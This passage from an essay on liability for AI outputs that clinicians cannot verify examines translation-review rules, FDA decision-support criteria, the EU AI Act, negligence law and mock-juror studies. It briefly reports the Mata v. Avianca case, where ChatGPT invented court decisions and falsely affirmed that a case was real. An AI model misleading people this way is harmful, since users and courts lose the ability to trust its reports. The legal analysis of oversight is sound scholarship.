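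Hospitals and AI companies currently have different supervisors, and nobody oversees the whole chain, so information can get lost between them and each can blame the other. Joint accountability addresses this. In the case of the seizure sentence, it would give the software company a reason to tell the hospital which medical terms its program handles badly, and the hospital a reason to report errors to the company.

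But the proposal needs more detail before anyone could use it. A hospital and a software company that are jointly accountable still have no common procedure for answering a patient, and by List's standard they are two agents cooperating. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework and that it needs more work to put into practice. They also rely on explanations of AI outputs to help clinicians and developers share information, but an explanation of the program's choice of Chinese characters would help its developers more than it would help a physician who can't read them.

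In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) says that being responsible includes being ready to justify one's actions to the people they affect, and acting in ways one can justify to them. She is less concerned with who is liable for a particular harm. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that people share a duty to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that someone is assigned to solve them.

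She also draws on Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops, where consumers, manufacturers and governments can each plead ignorance or lack of power. Young holds that everyone who takes part in an unjust system, including the exploited workers, shares responsibility for changing it, though people with more power have to do more. This shared responsibility supplements individual liability, so nobody can use it to escape blame for their own acts.

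Buddeberg's approach suits a problem that is hard to see in any single case. In Martos and colleagues' tests, errors likely to affect care were far more common in the translation program's Somali output than in its Spanish output. No individual physician caused that difference. Hospitals buy the program, companies decide which languages to improve, and health authorities decide what to pay for interpreters. Somali-speaking patients may know best what has gone wrong but have little power to change it alone. A shared duty to expose the disparity and press for better translations makes sense, even if every physician acted reasonably.

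It doesn't tell a patient who must answer for a particular sentence. Buddeberg accepts this limit for human supervisors, too. If nobody understands why an AI system reached its result, she writes, the person overseeing it can't justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system. The physician is in much the same position with the Chinese wording.

### What blaming the pair would add

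A pair can't make amends as a unit. It has no money to compensate the patient. The hospital can retrain the physician and the company can update the program, but by then the pair may no longer exist, because a colleague is using the program instead. When the report on the infected blood scandal came out, the prime minister and the head of the health service in England apologised on behalf of the state and the service. Nobody holds an office that allows them to speak for the pair, so any apology would come from the physician.

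Blaming the pair could also let others off too easily. Finding one more party at fault doesn't make the others less at fault. If two nurses each skip the same dose check, neither is less at fault because the other skipped it too. But people can easily treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, and a hospital that attributed an error to "the physician and the AI" might benefit from that mistake, especially if its own decisions went unmentioned.

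*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* raises a more general objection, that holding even corporations morally responsible achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it. The managers' vote suggests a reply, because blaming the hospital in that case identifies a fault in how it makes decisions, which we could miss if we examined only what each manager thought. The objection is much stronger against the pair of physician and AI. Once the physician has answered for releasing the page, the hospital for its staffing and choice of software, and the company for any weaknesses it knew about, only the wording is left to answer for. Calling the pair responsible for the wording wouldn't give us anyone who could explain it.

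Looking at the pair can still reveal faults that don't show up in either member. In the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, physicians who saw a backtranslation refused a dangerous antibiotic instruction much more often than those who saw a quality label, although the translation was the same. If a hospital installed the labels and a patient received that instruction, the choice to show labels instead of backtranslations might be the most important mistake. Testing the physician and the program separately wouldn't reveal it, but whoever made that choice would be the person to ask about it.

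Mixed groups of humans and AI with their own goals and procedures are different, because the group can be to blame for a failure that is no individual's fault. But the most likely examples are organisations such as hospitals and aircraft manufacturers, so holding the group responsible means holding the employer responsible. As AI agents take over more of the work, the employer has to keep people in positions where they can still see what the organisation is doing and stop it.

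## Whom do present rules hold responsible?

Legislators and courts have to decide what a hospital must do when its staff can't check an AI system's output, and who pays if the output harms someone. Their rules differ mainly in what they require of the person who can't check the output.

### A translator has to review the page

For the emergency physician's Chinese page, US law requires help from someone else. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, forbids discrimination in health care, including against people who speak little English. It covers almost every US hospital, clinic and insurer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, these organisations must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if any one of three conditions holds:

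- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The seizure sentence meets all three conditions because a wrong drug could cause another seizure, the drug names are technical, and "bridge" isn't meant literally. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one condition.

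A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing both languages, handle specialised vocabulary and keep patients' information confidential. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, warned in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. A bilingual nurse might quickly spot the error "Clonazepam-am-bridge" and still not count as a qualified translator.

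The rule provides a person who can answer for the Chinese wording, which no one could do after a program replaced the interpreter. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* proposes the same division of work, in which the program produces a first draft and the translator is responsible for the final review. The organisation has the legal duty to arrange the review, so a physician employed by a hospital doesn't have to pay the translator.

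The rule is harder to apply at night, when no translator is available. Language services must be timely as well as accurate, and a professional translation can take days. In its 2024 letter, HHS accepts that a translator sometimes can't review a text until an emergency has passed, such as when an emergency medical technician has to treat someone urgently. A translator must then check the text as soon as practicable. This is close to the philosophers' advice to do the next best thing. However, sending a patient home at night may not count as an emergency, Nguyen calls the exception narrow, and the letter isn't binding.

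The rule was still in force in the edition of the regulations dated July 20, 2026. A federal court had struck down the same regulations' provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest, including the protections based on national origin, which cover language.

In July 2026, HHS ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law. This liability covered policies that harm one group more than others, even if nobody intends it. It fitted the problem well because hospitals seldom intend their Somali translations to be worse than their Spanish ones. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change applies only to Title VI. The duty to have a translator review the page comes from Section 1557, so it remains. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025)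 explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the 2025 executive order making English the official language doesn't affect this duty either, because the order applies only to federal agencies.

The evidence on whether hospitals comply is only indirect. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which just 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Most of the others presumably got instructions in English rather than an unreviewed translation. *Utilization and perceptions of language assistance services by medical trainees*, a survey at one institution, found that the vast majority of residents weren't familiar with the institution's written translation service. It also reports that clinicians often use general programs such as Google's. In another survey, more than half of US physicians already used AI translation or planned to, so unreviewed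 translations are probably common.

Organisations can also break the rule by misjudging which texts are critical. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, found that health care organisations in California were trying AI translation to support human translators on texts they considered low-risk. These included notes for patients after discharge, which could easily contain instructions about drugs.

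Enforcement depends partly on complaints, and a patient who can't read the English original may never learn that the translation was wrong. Some states require a warning instead. California, for example, requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A disclaimer is better than nothing, since it may lead the patient to ask a bilingual relative, but it leaves the checking to the patient, who is no better able to do it than the physician.

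### Can the clinician review the reasons?

For software that gives clinicians recommendations, US law makes more depend on the clinician. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from this regulation. As set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

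1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

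Under the fourth criterion, if a clinician can examine the reasons for a recommendation, the law leaves checking it to the clinician. Otherwise, FDA oversees the software as a device. This is sensible as long as the cases in which clinicians can "review the basis" are the ones in which they can catch errors.

FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria twice in January 2026. It issued the first revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The second, dated January 29, replaced the first. Neither is legally binding, but both describe for companies when FDA intends to act.

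One revision concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA holds that such software fails the third criterion because one specific answer may replace a clinician's judgement, whereas a list of treatment options supports it. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

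The experiments give little reason to think lists are safer, since radiologists did worst with a ranked list of diagnoses. The greater risk in FDA's new policy is that the software may offer only one option when others are also appropriate. A physician who sees one antibiotic has no sign that another was worth considering.

FDA also changed its reasoning about software for time-critical decisions. Under its 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion. It now fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach stays the same, and FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions are time-critical. FDA's examples help a little, since software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can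 benefit from the new leniency, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

FDA justifies this limit by citing automation bias. It describes errors of commission and omission, and argues that the bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. FDA therefore considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates. That is reasonable, but time alone doesn't protect people. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's trial even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

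### Seeing a basis and verifying an answer

The FDA uses "basis" to mean two different things. In one of its examples, software lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure by matching the patient's record to practice guidelines. The physician can open the guideline, find the criterion and compare it with the patient's laboratory results to verify that the recommendation follows from the guideline, without relying on the software.

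A program that has learned from data may not base its recommendations on a guideline. FDA recommends that its developer describe in plain language the general method (which can be "AI/ML techniques"), the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. A physician can use this information to judge whether the program has worked well for similar patients, but not whether a particular recommendation is right.

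A clinician can review the basis for an answer, in FDA's sense, without being able to verify the answer. Seeing the basis can even make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations seemed to do for physicians in dermatology.

FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation as intended. A useful test would include wrong recommendations, show clinicians the basis for each one, and count how many they reject. If they reject few, the fourth criterion relies on a check that doesn't work to exempt software from regulation.

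### What Europe expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices, in addition to other safeguards. It doesn't exempt software on the grounds that a person can review it. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

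Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties might not cover a discharge page anyway, because a general translation program probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

Qazi's trial showed that people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. They can also understand a system's limits without being able to tell when it has exceeded them. A physician may know that a translation program mishandles medical abbreviations but not know which Chinese sentence contains the mistake.

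Article 14 requires verification only when a system identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera image. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule is sensible for faces because people can compare two photographs. Confirmation by two physicians who can't read Chinese, however, would give no further assurance that the discharge page was correct.

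The EU has a separate law on compensation, the Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It makes producers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, they only have to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it is true unless the producer proves otherwise.

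This spares a patient from having to explain how a neural network chose a word, but it leaves open whether a translation program with a 2% error rate is defective. A producer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect translations, or that it had warned against medical use. Still, the directive can make the producer liable even when nobody could verify the output and nobody is to blame. The producer can test its program on thousands of sentences and spread the cost of the remaining errors over all its customers.

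### Pricing a precaution

Where no special rule applies, an injured patient usually has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. US courts tend to judge physicians by what competent colleagues would have done. For reasonable care in general, lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution and

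B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose one unchecked Chinese page in 1,000 leads to serious harm, which costs $500,000 on average. The expected loss is then $500 per page, and a translator who catches 80% of the dangerous errors prevents $400 of it. These figures are invented, but the prices used below for a translator (30 cents a word) and a telephone interpreter ($5 a minute) are the top of the ranges Haynes gives.

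| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translator checks the 300-word page | $90 | $400 | Yes |
| A telephone interpreter spends ten minutes asking the patient what the page tells them to do | $50 | $250 | Yes |
| The hospital keeps the patient overnight until a translator arrives | $3,000 | $400 | No |
| The physician checks the Chinese alone | Impossible tonight | $400 | No |

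*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Htin, covers the last row. Htin imagines a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns of pixels that no human eye can see. If the law expects the clinician to verify the result, the burden "effectively approaches infinity", and the formula either gives no answer or clears the clinician every time. Without a usable standard, Htin argues, courts fall back on hindsight and infer from the accident that somebody was careless.

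This is a good argument against a duty to verify, but not against negligence law as a whole, as the rest of the table shows. The patient's lawyer can argue that the physician should have called a telephone interpreter, who would have cost $50, without claiming that the physician should have read the Chinese.

The answer can also differ for the physician and the hospital. On a night without a translator or a telephone interpreter, the physician may have had no precaution worth its cost. But if the hospital hands out 2,000 such pages a year, keeping translators on call could prevent 2,000 × $400 = $800,000 of expected loss. If this costs $150,000 a year, the hospital is negligent for not doing it, even if the physician did nothing wrong that night.

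Older malpractice cases also concerned missing precautions of this kind. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study of 35 US malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved serious language barriers and together cost more than $5 million. In 32 of them, the providers hadn't used a competent interpreter.

Htin proposes replacing the impossible duty with several that people can carry out. Organisations that use AI would have to train staff on simulated failures and design the work so that the human can contribute. For example, a judge might write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. If they did not, courts would presume them negligent when their AI caused harm that nobody could explain. Both groups would have to monitor their systems and report failures to a shared database.

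The database may be the most useful part for outputs that neither the human nor the AI can check. A hospital needs an estimate of P to apply the Hand formula, and at present it would have to guess how often its program makes dangerous errors in Somali. Once the errors are on record, a hospital can no longer claim that it couldn't have foreseen them.

Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Htin would make it a breach of duty to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting unless it gives confidence signals and highlights the data that influenced its output. Neither feature stopped people from following wrong advice in the experiments with fact-checkers and clinicians, so a hospital could satisfy the duty by buying both and still catch no more errors. Likewise, a developer could follow a risk-management standard and still sell a program that translates Somali badly. Published error rates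 for each language would be a better defence.

Htin also relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The software company is probably that party for errors in Chinese medical vocabulary, because it can fix "bridge" once for all its customers. The physician is that party for a typing mistake in tonight's instructions. The principle therefore supports dividing liability by the kind of error rather than putting all of it on one party.

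### Lawyers who could have looked it up

Courts have been much less forgiving when the check was easy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and his firm filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. A federal judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He faulted the lawyers for submitting invented decisions and for standing by them after the court asked for copies, but he didn't object to the use of AI as such.

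One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. The answer was yes, but it came from the same source as the citation, so it didn't verify the case. A legal database would have shown within minutes whether the case existed, so the burden of checking, B in the Hand formula, was close to zero. The colleague who signed the document hadn't looked up the cases either, but his signature still made him responsible for its contents.

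Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. The lawyers could read the language, had access to the database and belonged to a profession whose members have to check their citations, so it doesn't follow that anyone who passes on AI output must answer for every error in it. A closer parallel to the physician would be a lawyer who can't read Chinese and files a machine translation of a Chinese contract. The court would probably ask why the lawyer hadn't hired a translator, but wouldn't expect the lawyer to have noticed a wrong character.

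### How mock jurors treat physicians

Juries may not draw such distinctions, so physicians have to consider how a decision would look after a patient is harmed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a short account of a physician who received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was either standard or unusual, the physician either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect physicians.

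In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About three quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the problem and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Between half and two thirds did so if the AI had missed it too. In the brain-bleed version, participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

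That last result suggests that jurors can take a system's record into account if someone explains it to them. Without that explanation, a single flag looks damning after the event, even if most flags are false.

Participants in both experiments read short cases, without hearing opposing lawyers or deliberating as a jury. If real juries behave similarly, physicians have a reason to follow AI advice whether or not it is good, because agreeing with it offers some protection and disagreeing can look reckless. According to Htin, social workers who use risk scores also face pressure from both sides, since people blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

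The pressure on the emergency physician could work against the patient. If a quality estimation model labels the seizure sentence consistent with the source, the label might help the physician in court without making the sentence any safer. If the model flags an adequate sentence, the physician may withhold useful instructions rather than ignore the warning.

### Should the law require human oversight at all?

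*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. That same human can be blamed if something goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

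Htin's example of this is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly.

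Green would instead require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it.

The US translation rule would do fairly well by that standard. People who read both languages can find dangerous errors, and the studies of discharge instructions rely on them to do so. A hospital would still have to test how many errors its reviewers miss. A rule that made the physician certify the Chinese translation would clearly fail. The FDA's fourth criterion falls in between, since clinicians can check a recommendation against a guideline but often can't check one that a model has learned from data.

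There is still a case for giving the physician some legal duty. Physicians catch some errors, as they did with the backtranslated seizure sentence. They also know things that the software company and the hospital's managers don't, such as whether a patient is about to start a new drug and has a daughter who reads English. If the law required nothing of them, they would have less reason to call an interpreter, and a hospital could more easily replace them with someone who only prints the page.

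The duty must consist of things the physician can do. A court can find out whether the physician called the interpreter, read the warning on the screen, told the patient that nobody had checked the page, and arranged for a translator to see it in the morning. It can also ask whether the hospital would have let the physician refuse to send the patient home.
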